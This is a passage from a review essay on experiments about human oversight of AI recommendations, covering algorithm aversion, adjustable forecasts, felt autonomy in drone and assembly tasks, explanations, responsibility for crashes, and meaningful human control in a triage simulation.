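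The effect also occurs with human advisers. In a supplementary experiment, participants could commit to either their own forecasts or an adviser's. The adviser was another person for some participants and an algorithm for others. Letting participants adjust the advice by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent. The increases are nearly the same, so people seem reluctant to commit fully to any adviser they know is fallible.

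### Trust, understanding and compliance

Participants in the first two studies chose before adjusting anything, so their choices reflect what they expected to like. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a procedure to use for ten forecasts, then asked them about it. Half received the model's forecasts and could not change them. The rest could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or without limit.

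People who could make adjustments were more satisfied with the procedure, by about half a standard deviation judging from the reported statistics. Limiting the adjustments did not affect satisfaction. People who could make adjustments were also slightly more confident that the procedure had performed well, but this difference was not significant.

The participants then learned how accurate their first ten forecasts had been and chose a procedure for making ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. The group that had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to themselves.

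This fits the idea that control builds trust, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the procedure may have improved people's opinion of the model. They also point out a simpler explanation, which is that participants who tried to improve on the model may have learned that they could not. Participants who only received the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they got no feedback on how badly they would have done.

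In three experiments reported in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*, Westphal, Vössing and colleagues (2023) gave people "decision control", the power to adjust an AI system's recommendations, and explanations of how the system had reasoned. Decision control increased people's trust in the system and their perceived understanding of it, and made them more likely to comply with its recommendations.

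Explanations had mixed effects. The researchers started from cognitive load theory, which holds that people can process only a limited amount of information at once, so even relevant information can hinder them. Explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex. Whether they helped overall depended on how well a person coped with complex tasks, and an explanation that did not suit the user could lower both compliance and the user's opinion of the system. Westphal and colleagues think this may explain why earlier studies of explanations had inconsistent results.

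It is odd that decision control improves understanding, since being allowed to change a recommendation gives people no information about how the system produced it. Perhaps people examine a recommendation more carefully when they can change it. Or perhaps people who like an arrangement rate everything about it more favourably, so their ratings of trust and understanding rise together without either causing the other.

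The increase in compliance is also a concern for anyone who wants human oversight as a safeguard. An employer may be pleased that staff depart from recommendations less often once they have the power to do so, but a regulator who required that power so that people would catch errors has less reason to be. Compliance is a form of reliance, and more of it improves decisions only when the recommendations are better than what people would have decided otherwise.

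### Control over the system, and control through a colleague

People can have control over an AI's recommendations without editing them. They could set the system's priorities beforehand, for example, or a colleague could check its work for them. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "proxy agency" for influence through others who act on one's behalf. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches in an online study of hiring. It cites a Salesforce survey on what would increase people's trust in AI systems, in which 35 per cent of respondents mentioned human validation of outputs and 32 per cent greater user control.

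The 181 participants imagined leading a team and having to fill a vacancy. They rated how well each of three fictional applicants suited the job, received a recommendation, and then gave a final rating. Everyone was free to ignore the recommendation. The researchers averaged the weight of advice across the three applicants.

| Group | What participants received | Mean weight of advice | Standard deviation | p for difference from low control |
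|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low control | The AI system's recommendation | 0.06 | 0.64 | – |
| Direct control | The same, after setting the system's priorities and choosing what information it should use | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.023 |
| Colleague used the AI | A recommendation from a colleague who had used the system | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.068 |
| Colleague verified the AI | The system's recommendation, which an experienced colleague had checked | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.011 |

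Zysk and colleagues made four comparisons, including one between direct control and the two groups with a colleague. Making more comparisons increases the odds that one will look significant by chance, so they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.0125. Only verification by a colleague had a significant effect at that threshold. But the verification and direct control groups had nearly the same average (0.33 and 0.30), so the results do not show that verification works and direct control doesn't.

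The study's AI system did not exist, and participants received the same recommendations whatever priorities they had set. Zysk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have weakened the effect of direct control. The paper reports its overall test with 3 and 183 degrees of freedom, which would require 187 participants. With four groups and 181 people, the second figure should be 177. The reported effect size also matches 183, so the analysis may have included people whom the paper describes as excluded. Correcting this would hardly change the result, but it is unclear which participants the averages describe.

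The low-control group, which serves as the baseline, is unusual because its members barely moved towards the recommendation on average. The standard deviation of 0.64 is so large relative to this average that some participants must have had negative values, meaning they moved away from the advice. Each participant rated only three applicants, so a few extreme values from first ratings close to the recommendation could have lowered the average of this group of 46 and made the other three groups look more responsive.

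Nobody asked the participants how much control they felt they had, so we can only infer it from the design. The inference is least convincing for the one group that differed significantly. Those participants heard that an experienced colleague had already checked the recommendation, which gave them a reason to think it was correct but no power over it. If a loan officer followed software more closely because her manager had approved its suggestions, we would not normally say she felt more in control.

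The baseline also may not count as low control. Its participants made the final decision on every applicant, and Zysk and colleagues note that Westphal and colleagues used a similar arrangement as their high-control condition. Participants may already have felt they had plenty of control, which would leave little for the settings to add.

### What the adjustments did to accuracy

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. One purpose of human oversight is to catch the machine's mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people who can adjust an algorithm's recommendations do so when they should.

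The researchers used the same forecasting task and statistical model as Dietvorst and colleagues, with 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students at a technical university. Participants chose between recommendations from the model and from another person, choosing again for each block of five students whose results they predicted. The researchers selected recommendations that never differed by more than 2 percentiles between the two sources, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184 could adjust it without limit. The researchers sometimes gave this second group recommendations from the source they had not chosen, to test whether people handle advice better when they have chosen its source. They found no clear difference.

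Uptake here means choosing an algorithm's advice over a person's, whereas in the earlier studies it meant choosing the algorithm over one's own judgement. Participants who could not adjust the recommendations still chose the algorithm in 66 per cent of cases, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could.

Participants who could adjust the AI's recommendations were also more confident in their predictions, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 for the others. But their predictions were slightly less accurate, missing by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for predictions that participants could not adjust. The difference is only about 3 per cent and just significant (p = 0.04). Since all participants received nearly identical recommendations, the adjustments must have caused it.

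Participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, although each was already filled in and they could have submitted it with a click. Sele and Chugunova classed a quarter of the recommendations, those that missed by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. But participants adjusted these slightly less often than the rest (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent) and, when they did adjust them, by less (9.6 percentiles on average compared with 11.3).

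Changing a recommendation without knowing whether it is too high or too low does no harm on average if the recommendation is very bad, but makes a good one worse. Suppose somebody makes such changes by 11 percentiles, and half of them go in the right direction. If the recommendation was 30 percentiles off, her prediction will be 19 or 41 off, which still averages 30. If the recommendation was only 5 off, her prediction will be 6 or 16 off, an average of 11. Participants who made many changes of this size, slightly more often where the recommendation was nearly right, were bound to lose accuracy unless they were good at judging which direction to change it.

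Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an emergency brake. That is true for this task, but the participants had little chance of succeeding. They had the same nine facts about each student that the model used. When the model missed by 30 percentiles, it would usually be because the student had done unusually well or badly for somebody with that profile, which participants could not see on the screen. They also received no feedback during the task, so they could not learn when to intervene. A loan officer who has spoken to the applicant's employer is better placed to do so. Dietvorst and colleagues mention earlier research in which large adjustments sometimes improved forecasts because the forecasters had important information that the algorithm lacked.

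Participants treated advice from an algorithm slightly differently from advice from another person. They changed the algorithm's recommendations as often as the person's, but by less, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation bias. In their summary for lawyers, *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, they describe people as less likely to adjust algorithmic recommendations, but in the paper only the size of the changes differed.

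People may also miss errors because the advice has already shaped their opinion. In the first forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, one group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as they pleased. Their own forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who had not seen it. This made the group more accurate, because the model was better than they were. The same influence makes people less accurate when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in a simulated legal process and found that incorrect algorithmic support affected their judgements.

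Dietvorst and colleagues found that people performed better when they could adjust the model, even if adjustments reduce accuracy. This is because people who turned the model down in the earlier studies used their own forecasts, which were much worse. In the second round of the third study, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on themselves, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, and 17.9 for those who could move it by up to 10 percentiles. These figures are only a rough guide because people had chosen their own procedures. Combined with the shares from the second study, they suggest an average error of about 21.5 when nobody may adjust the model and 47 per cent use it, and about 19.8 when people may adjust it by up to 10 percentiles and 71 per cent use it.

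Permission to adjust helps because it persuades people to use a model that is better than they are, but the adjustments themselves add little. In the first round of the third study, where participants could not refuse the model, those who received its forecasts unchanged did significantly better than those who could change them freely. An organisation whose staff are free to ignore a good system may therefore gain accuracy by letting them edit its recommendations. An organisation that can require staff to use the system would gain nothing from editing unless they have information the system lacks. In either case, a tight limit on edits reduces the accuracy lost to poor ones, but it also prevents a well-informed overseer from correcting a serious error.

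### Deciding for its own sake

Sele and Chugunova also asked participants how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions. The average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and more than 30 per cent chose 100. The researchers suggest that people may not realise human involvement can make decisions worse, or that they may accept worse decisions to keep humans involved.

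Economists have studied whether people will pay for the right to decide. The right usually has instrumental value, because a person who decides for herself expects a result she prefers. It may also have intrinsic value, which is what she would give up to keep the decision even if she expected no better result. The two are hard to tell apart, since someone who insists on deciding may just be confident that she will decide well.

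Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated them with a two-part experiment. In the first part, one participant, the principal, could make the decisions about a project herself or delegate them to another participant, the agent, whose interests partly conflicted with hers. Whoever was in charge chose among the alternatives and decided how much effort to invest, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. The principal had to state the minimum effort from the agent for which she would hand over the decision. At that level, keeping control and delegating should be equally attractive to her, and each option amounts to a gamble with known chances and payoffs.

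In the second part, the researchers presented the same two gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no decision to make, and measured how much money each was worth to her. Suppose she values the lottery that corresponds to keeping control at 100 points and the one that corresponds to delegating at 115 (the figures are invented). She treated the two gambles as equally good in the first part, when the first one came with the right to decide, so she must have valued that right at about 15 points. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the gap, because it is already reflected in the values she gives both lotteries. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its instrumental benefit.

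The original researchers suspected that people value independence from another person, or power over one. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, a replication in France and Japan, refined the method to separate such motives and found that neither explained the result.

Because people valued making decisions for more than the power it gave them over someone else, the effect could well carry over to AI, although these experiments did not include an algorithm. An algorithm has no interests of its own, and overruling it gives nobody power over another person. The effect would help explain why so many people accepted a model once they could adjust its output by 2 percentiles. They may have wanted a decision to make, even one worth almost nothing in money.

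People can want to make a decision themselves without perceiving much control over its outcome. A principal who kept the decision might have felt that the outcome depended on luck, since the project could fail whatever she did. A loan officer might value her right to overrule the software without believing that she has much influence on the result, just as she might value her vote in a national election.

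### Felt control, measured or assumed

The forecasting experiments varied how much control people had, but recorded outcomes other than how much control they felt. Journalists and researchers still often treat the experiments as evidence about felt control. For example, Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, interviewed two of the researchers in *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* and introduced their work as a finding that control is "at the core of the matter".

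| Study | What the researchers varied | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | How far people could change a model's forecasts | Choice of the model, satisfaction, confidence, accuracy |
| Westphal and colleagues | Power to adjust recommendations, and explanations | Trust, understanding, compliance |
| Zysk and colleagues | Settings, and a colleague's involvement | Weight of advice |
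| Sele and Chugunova | Whether people could adjust a recommendation | Choice of adviser, confidence, accuracy |
| Bartling and colleagues | Who held the right to decide | Money value of that right |

None of these outcomes measures how much people believed they determined the result. Satisfaction comes closest, but people can be satisfied with a procedure because it is easy or interesting. Confidence in a forecast is about its accuracy, and people can be very confident in a forecast they had no part in making. In the experiment with a simulated delivery drone, by contrast, participants were asked directly about their freedom to make decisions.

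The first step of the argument, that having the final say makes people feel in control, therefore depends on other research. The flight-simulator and assembly experiments give it some support, since participants in both reported more agency or autonomy when the system left something to them. But participants in the simulator could not reject what the system chose, so these results do not isolate the effect of being able to overrule it.

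The evidence that control increases trust and reliance is stronger for the power to adjust recommendations than for the feeling of control. Westphal and colleagues found that the power to adjust raised both trust and compliance, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that it had a large effect on choice in two separate samples. A feeling of control is one possible explanation for these effects, but there are others. People may use an adjustable system because they think they can improve it, because they want their own work to count, or because they enjoy having something to decide.

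To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to randomly assign who can adjust the recommendations, ask participants how much they determined the outcome, and check whether those answers predict their use of the system. They would also need to vary how much control people feel while keeping their actual control the same, because liking a system may itself lead people to report more control over it. The hiring study came close to this by giving participants settings that appeared to influence the recommendations but did not. However, participants were not asked how much control they felt, so the study cannot show whether the settings affected that feeling.

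## Experiments in which the AI narrows or explains the choice

Several experiments have asked people how free they feel to decide when an AI system supports them. The researchers took a task that a person could do alone and added a system that removed options, supplied information or explained a recommendation. This resembles the second bank in the loan example, where ratings fell from 6 to 4. Some experiments compare only different kinds of support, so they cannot measure how far ratings fall when people who worked alone first get support.

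### Six actions, some greyed out

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the system narrowed the choice by blocking actions. The analysis included 274 online participants, who presumably had little experience of flying drones. Each watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone, with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. After 30 seconds, a sound announced a critical situation, such as a broken camera, bad weather or an obstacle, and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, six actions replaced the video: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose.

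One group could select any of the six actions. The others could select four, two or only one, and saw the rest greyed out as actions the AI system did not recommend. The system was simulated. In each of the first nine situations, exactly one action saved the drone, and every group could select it. The wrong actions available to the two- and four-action groups were the ones people had chosen most often in an earlier study. After each decision, participants explained it in writing and then learned whether the drone had crashed. In the tenth situation, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

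Participants filled in a questionnaire after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth decisions, rating each statement from 1 to 7. It had the two autonomy statements described earlier, about deciding independently and being restricted by the available actions, and two statements about meaningfulness: "The work I do is important" and "The work I do is meaningful."

Participants who could select only one action felt less autonomous than those who could select two, four or six (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The other three groups did not differ reliably from one another. The one-action group also found the work less meaningful than the two- and six-action groups did, but the difference from the four-action group was not significant. All four groups had about the same amount of fun, and the one-action group found the task less demanding than the four- and six-action groups did.

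Faas and colleagues also fitted a regression model to see how autonomy ratings changed over time. After the first decision, the estimated rating was 4.31 in the one-action group and 4.76 in the six-action group, a difference that was not significant. By the ninth decision, the rating had fallen to 4.17 in the one-action group and risen to 5.05 in the six-action group. The gap had grown from 0.45 to 0.88, a significant increase.

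| Selectable actions | After 1st decision | After 5th | After 9th | After 10th (unavoidable crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

The gap between the one-action and six-action groups had reached 0.95 by the fifth decision and then stayed about the same, although the paper describes the effect as growing stronger over time. Two thirds of the growth between the first and ninth decisions came from the six-action group feeling freer, and one third came from the one-action group feeling more restricted. People with a choice may have gained confidence as they learned the task, while people with a single button had less to learn.

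The one-action group's ratings were surprisingly high, averaging close to the middle of the scale, even though these participants could only press the one available button or let the drone crash. Some may have read the instruments, worked out what the drone should do and found that the system had offered that action. According to self-determination theory, a person who does what she would have chosen anyway can still act autonomously.

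### Accuracy and the feeling of autonomy

Participants who could select only one action saved the drone more often than the other participants and decided faster. The design guaranteed their accuracy, because the only action they could select in the first nine situations was the right one and they just had to press it in time. If the system had blocked the right action even once, everyone in this group would have lost the drone, including those who knew what to do. Faas and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on a reliable system and consider perfect recommendations unrealistic. They do think the arrangement is realistic, since a law requiring human oversight may leave someone to approve whatever the system recommends.

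Blocking only some of the wrong actions helped much less. Over the nine situations, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. This is probably because the tempting wrong actions remained, and few people would have chosen the blocked ones anyway. A shorter list may still help beginners. In the regression, the six-action group started about 15 percentage points behind the two-action group, but most of that difference had gone by the ninth decision. Even with two actions, participants initially chose correctly only about half the time, roughly what they would have achieved by guessing.

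Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each additional point on the autonomy scale, among people who had the same number of actions and had made the same number of decisions. Faas and colleagues see this as support for the idea that autonomy contributes to performance.

However, Faas and colleagues randomly assigned the number of actions, not the feeling of autonomy. Participants rated their autonomy after learning whether the drone had crashed, and one of the two statements they rated concerned being able to make decisions "about how to prevent crashes". Participants who had just prevented several crashes had good reason to agree. People who understood the instruments may also have performed better and felt freer. Faas and colleagues expect motivation and performance to influence each other.

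### Feeling responsible for the crash

The same participants also rated who was responsible for the final crash. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) use these ratings in *Don't blame me* to study felt moral responsibility. Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed causally to it and understood the situation well enough. An overseer left with only one option by the system may fail the first condition and perhaps also the second.

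Participants with one selectable action agreed less with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly. Participants with one action also gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and of how far they could have foreseen it and understood why it happened. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups, so participants with one action did not shift responsibility to the developer. They may have shifted some to the system. The paper's abstract reports no difference in ratings of the system's responsibility, but the results include a significant one between the one- and six-action groups.

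These results present a dilemma for anyone who requires human oversight so that somebody answers for the outcome. Blocking dangerous actions can make the drone safer, but an overseer left with only one action may no longer feel responsible. Similarly, a loan officer whose software showed her only a "confirm" button would make fewer mistakes as long as the software was right, but she would probably feel less responsible for a default than a colleague who could also have refused the loan.

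The word "responsible" is ambiguous here. People say that a worn cable was responsible for a fire without blaming the cable, and participants may have used the word the same way about the drone's system. A single statement about a crash cannot establish whether they meant it in a moral sense. Faas and colleagues' conclusion that participants treated the AI system as a moral agent, which most philosophers would consider a mistake, depends on that sense.

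Participants with a choice also felt more responsible, although every action would have failed and they had no more influence on this crash than participants without one. Someone who had picked one of six actions could suspect that another would have worked, while someone with only one action knew there was nothing else to try. The difference in felt responsibility therefore reflects a mistaken belief that another action could have prevented the crash.

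### Support on request and support that decides

The way an AI system delivers help can affect how free people feel, even when it leaves every option open. De Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede (2021), in *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 423 students a logic puzzle in which they acted as a project manager and worked out the role and hours of each of four employees. A chatbot supplied the clues. It asked some students whether they wanted more information and what kind, and sent the others everything automatically. Both groups received the same amount of information.

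Students who could ask for the clues rated their autonomy about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than students who received them without asking (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.89). This is a moderate effect for a small freedom, since the students controlled only when they received the clues. They could not change what the chatbot knew, and it proposed no answers for them to reject.

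Faas and colleagues summarise this experiment as showing that people with automatic support performed better, but the published results do not compare the two groups' accuracy. They come from a statistical model relating ratings to performance, in which students who felt more autonomous were somewhat less accurate (standardised coefficient −0.16). The simple correlation between felt autonomy and accuracy was practically zero (0.03), so the negative coefficient depends on what else the model includes. The drone experiment found a positive link. Neither team varied the feeling of autonomy while holding everything else constant, so the two findings provide little evidence about whether that feeling helps or harms performance.

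The chatbot followed a script, and de Vreede and colleagues admit that presenting the clues through an AI system may have made little difference, because people could have read them without it. Their result is best understood as evidence about providing information on request. A similar experiment with loan officers would compare a button that reveals the applicant's credit score with a score that is always on the screen. The button would let a loan officer form her own opinion before looking at the score, which the puzzle did not require.

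In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024), Passalacqua and colleagues compared a system that informs a decision with one that makes it, in training for factory work. In their experiment, 102 students acted as the last worker on a snowshoe assembly line. For each of 30 snowshoes, a student checked whether previous workers had made a mistake, recorded the result, and completed the assembly if there was no mistake. Six of the snowshoes had a fault. One group trained without AI. A second received suggestions from an error-detection system and made the final decision. In the third, the system decided and the students had to accept its decision. All the students then checked another 30 snowshoes without AI, which simulated a failure of the system.

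Full automation during training reduced perceived autonomy, motivation and skill acquisition. Students who had trained with suggestions were more motivated and engaged, and coped better when the AI was removed. The researchers had told everyone at the start that the AI would be gone in the second part, so even the fully automated group had a reason to learn. Apparently this did not make up for their lack of practice in making decisions.

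The two systems also differed in reliability. The one that decided was always right, while the one that made suggestions missed one of the six faults. The researchers told students how reliable it was, so those who received suggestions knew they had to keep checking. Students in the fully automated group could gain nothing from checking. Some of the difference in learning, and perhaps in felt autonomy, may come from knowing they had to check rather than from having the final say. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a system that decided but sometimes missed a fault, or one that made suggestions and was always right.

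Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI* that automating some decisions can support autonomy, competence and a sense of meaningful work, but that these benefits decline beyond a critical boundary. This resembles the tracking task described earlier, in which participants felt more in control with modest computer assistance and less with nearly complete assistance. It also means that support does not always lower felt autonomy, though it does in the loan example. The 2025 paper also had 102 participants in a simulated manufacturing line, so it may describe the same people and should not count as independent confirmation. The researchers compared only a partial and a full version of the system, so they could not say where between them the boundary lies.

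### Recommendations with reasons

Designers often add explanations to AI recommendations so that people can judge the recommendations for themselves. An explanation might make people feel more autonomous by letting them make an informed choice, or less autonomous because the reasoning already appears to be done and they are left to approve the result. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) tested these competing predictions with 557 students, most of them in business degrees.

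The students read about decisions in areas such as hiring, budgeting and choosing suppliers. They all saw the same AI recommendations, half as a brief statement and half with six to eight bullet points of reasons. After each scenario, the students rated seven statements from 1 to 5, including "I would have control over the final outcome" and "I would feel independent in making this choice."

Students who saw detailed reasons gave an average autonomy rating of 3.73, compared with 3.84 for those who saw the brief version (d = −0.19, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). This difference is equivalent to a student marking one of the seven statements one step lower in about three out of four scenarios.

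The paper gives no significance test for the overall difference, but its averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.02, so the effect may be real despite its small size. It is less clear how consistent the effect was across scenarios. The method section describes ten scenarios, but the results cover six, with a significant difference in two of them. After the last scenario, students also rated their autonomy in working with AI more generally, and the groups' ratings were practically equal (3.38 and 3.37).

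Margondai and colleagues attach most theoretical importance to openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas.

| Openness to experience | Detailed reasons | Brief recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (182 students) | 3.95 | 3.89 | +0.06 |
| Low (375 students) | 3.64 | 3.80 | −0.16 |

The researchers describe this as a complete reversal and propose systems that adapt their explanations to the user's personality, but the gain among open-minded students is too small to distinguish from zero with groups of this size. There is better evidence that explanations affected the two groups differently, since the reported figures imply a p-value of about 0.03 for that comparison. However, the researchers looked at five personality traits, gender, age and experience with AI, and with so many comparisons one such result could easily arise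 by chance. They also suggest that the effect disappears by ages 23 to 25, but among the few students aged 26 or over, the difference was 0.14, slightly larger than among the youngest.

The researchers offer three explanations for the overall effect, none of which they measured: detailed reasons make it harder to depart from a recommendation, present the system as the expert, or make the decision seem too complex to judge alone. The students read the situation and the recommendation and then rated how they would feel, without making a choice themselves, which is why the statements are worded with "would". A manager who had to choose between two candidates might use the reasons to find a weak point in the recommendation and so feel more in control of the decision.

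The seven statements also combine ideas that self-determination theory separates. A good explanation can make a person less independent of the system while giving her better grounds to endorse what she decides. She might then rate the statement about independence lower and the one about the decision reflecting her values higher, and an average over all seven would hide this. Taken at face value, the result is a reason to doubt that explanations will restore a feeling of autonomy, but the loss is too small to justify withholding them, especially if an overseer needs them to notice errors.

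### Predictions of what a person will choose

By predicting a person's choice, a system can make her feel that the choice isn't free, even if it leaves her options unchanged. Psychologists use the term reactance for an adverse reaction to a perceived loss of freedom. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, looked for reactance in the dictator game, in which one participant decides how much money to send to another, who has no say.

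The researchers trained an AI tool on earlier dictators' decisions to predict what each new dictator would do. Some dictators received their personal prediction before deciding. For others, an earlier participant in the role of "human overseer" had decided whether they would receive it. A baseline group received no prediction. Dictators sent less money when they saw a prediction, but they sent the least when the overseer had deliberately withheld it.

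Reactance could explain both findings, but neither establishes it. A dictator could have proved the prediction wrong by sending either more or less than predicted, and sending less also left her with more money. The prediction might instead have given people an excuse to be selfish, or shown them what others like them do. Dictators whose overseer withheld the prediction had no number to defy. If they were reacting to a loss of freedom, it was probably because another person had decided what they were allowed to know.

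A prediction also differs from a recommendation in that it concerns what a person will do rather than what she should do. The experiment is relevant to advisory AI systems mainly because the two can overlap in practice. If a loan officer's software suggested "refuse" because she usually refuses such applicants, she might feel that it was predicting her decision. If her manager decided which suggestions she could see, she might resent the manager more than the software.

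### Is a little choice enough?

Faas and colleagues conclude from the drone experiment that a system may be able to block ineffective actions without making people feel less autonomous, so long as it leaves them some choice. The averages fit this conclusion well. Over the four questionnaires, going from one selectable action to two raised the autonomy rating by about 0.6 points, and going from two to six added only about 0.2. The puzzle experiment also suggests that a little freedom matters, as do the forecasting studies in which many people accepted a model once they could adjust it slightly.

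The difference between two and six actions was not significant, but the study could have missed a real one. Differences between groups in the autonomy model have a standard error of roughly 0.25, so the true difference could plausibly be half a point, which is most of the difference between one action and two. After the unavoidable crash, the two-action group's rating fell from 4.81 to 4.36, while the six-action group's fell only from 5.05 to 4.79 and the four-action group's hardly changed. This may be chance, or a short list may feel restrictive when something goes wrong and people start to wonder what else they could have done.

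The system in the experiment also removed only the least attractive actions. It always kept the right action and the wrong ones that people found most plausible. A participant whose drone was running out of battery lost little when the system greyed out "fly higher". Suppose instead that a loan officer can approve an application, refuse it, offer a smaller loan or ask for a guarantor, and the software leaves only "approve" and "refuse". If she thinks a smaller loan is right, she still has two options but not the one she wants. The experiment doesn't show how she would feel, because its participants never lost the right action.

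Faas and colleagues suspect that restrictions would bother expert drone pilots more than expert overseers, who are used to intervening only at particular moments. Their participants made ten decisions, all in emergencies, in about ten minutes of actual work, whereas people who do a job for years have more time to notice its restrictions. However, participants who had four or six actions to choose from found the task more demanding than those with one, and too many options could leave people feeling unable to make an informed decision.

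The evidence that a system can combine safety with autonomy is also weaker than the ratings suggest. Leaving participants two actions preserved most of their feeling of autonomy but did not make them significantly more accurate than leaving all six. Accuracy clearly improved only when the restriction removed the choice altogether. A better system might block tempting mistakes and leave several good actions, but the drone task could not test this because only one action worked in each situation.

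If a little choice is enough, designers might also be able to rely on the pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues warn about. In their later paper, they report that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, which would suggest that people recognize pseudo-choices. Some of their evidence supports this. Participants offered one action could also reject it, but rejecting it could not save the drone, and they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Having this second option did not raise their ratings of autonomy or responsibility to the level of the other groups.

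In the tenth situation, however, no available action could save the drone, so participants who chose among two, four or six actions had only a pseudo-choice about the crash. They still felt more responsible than the one-action group, and those with four or six actions felt about as autonomous as they had at the start. Their nine earlier decisions had been real, which may have led them to assume that the tenth was too. The students who could ask the chatbot for clues also felt freer because of their requests, even though these changed only when they received the information, not what it contained.

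A pseudo-choice therefore seems to work when people cannot recognise it. The one-action group could easily see that doing nothing would not help, but nobody could tell in advance that the tenth drone could not be saved. A bank could exploit this by giving its loan officers a "risk tolerance" slider that barely affects the recommendations. The officers would probably feel freer for a while, and might also feel responsible for defaults they could not have prevented. To keep up the illusion, the bank would have to prevent them from comparing results at different settings, but such comparisons are also how they would learn to use a real control.

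Faas and colleagues argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy legal requirements such as those in the AI Act. That standard is hard to apply by counting options. In the first nine situations, participants with two actions had one that saved the drone and one that did not. The choice was meaningful because they did not know which was which and could use the instruments to find out. An overseer who cannot work out the answer can only guess, however many buttons she has. For cases where a reliable system does best by leaving her a single button, the later drone paper raises the question of whether the law should require a human overseer at all.

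## Whether feeling in control matches being in control

People can be wrong about their control in a particular case, as some participants were about the final crash in the drone task. Their sense of control might still be a useful guide in general, if overseers who feel in control can usually notice a wrong recommendation and change the outcome.

### Two officers with the same rating

Suppose two loan officers review the same 100 recommendations, each to approve or refuse a loan, and 10 of them are wrong. Both officers rate their control at 6 out of 7. One catches eight of the errors and the other catches two. (All these figures are invented.)

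| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Rated control, 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations changed, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Right recommendations changed, out of 90 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 94 | 88 |

If the bank had followed all the system's recommendations, it would have made 90 correct decisions. The first officer improves on that, and the second does slightly worse, though she feels just as much in control.

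Researchers can tell the officers apart only if they know which recommendations are wrong, so they must plant the errors themselves or use old cases with known outcomes. They also have to count changes to wrong and right recommendations separately, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all ten errors but also reject 90 correct recommendations. How often each officer agreed with the system (88 cases for the first, 94 for the second) would not show which of them was protecting the bank.

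The number of errors matters too. With ten errors, a gap between eight and two would rarely arise by chance, but one between six and four easily could. A low score is also weak evidence about an officer if nothing in the file could have alerted her to the errors.

Two officers are also too few to show whether ratings of control match actual control. With many overseers, researchers could test whether people who rate their control higher catch more errors, which would help a bank decide whose confidence to trust. They could also test whether an arrangement that raises the average rating also raises the average number of errors caught, which a bank needs to know when choosing software.

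### Three kinds of control in a triage simulation

Regulators and ethicists often ask for "meaningful human control" over AI systems, but they have not agreed on what it means or how to test for it. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it has three components. Subjective control is the experience of being in control. Normative control is the ability to make the human–AI team follow guidelines set by an outside authority, and moral control is the ability to make the team act on the person's own values.

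The researchers tested this in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. Twenty-one participants, none from the medical field, played a doctor in an emergency unit. In each round they sent 16 fictitious patients to intensive care (three beds), an ordinary ward (six beds) or home. They worked alone in the first round, then with an AI agent in three arrangements, in random order. In one, the agent gave statistics and advice and the participant decided. In another, the two divided the patients between them, and the agent handed back doubtful cases. In the third, the agent triaged all the patients using rules based partly on values the participant had stated beforehand, and the participant could no longer influence it.

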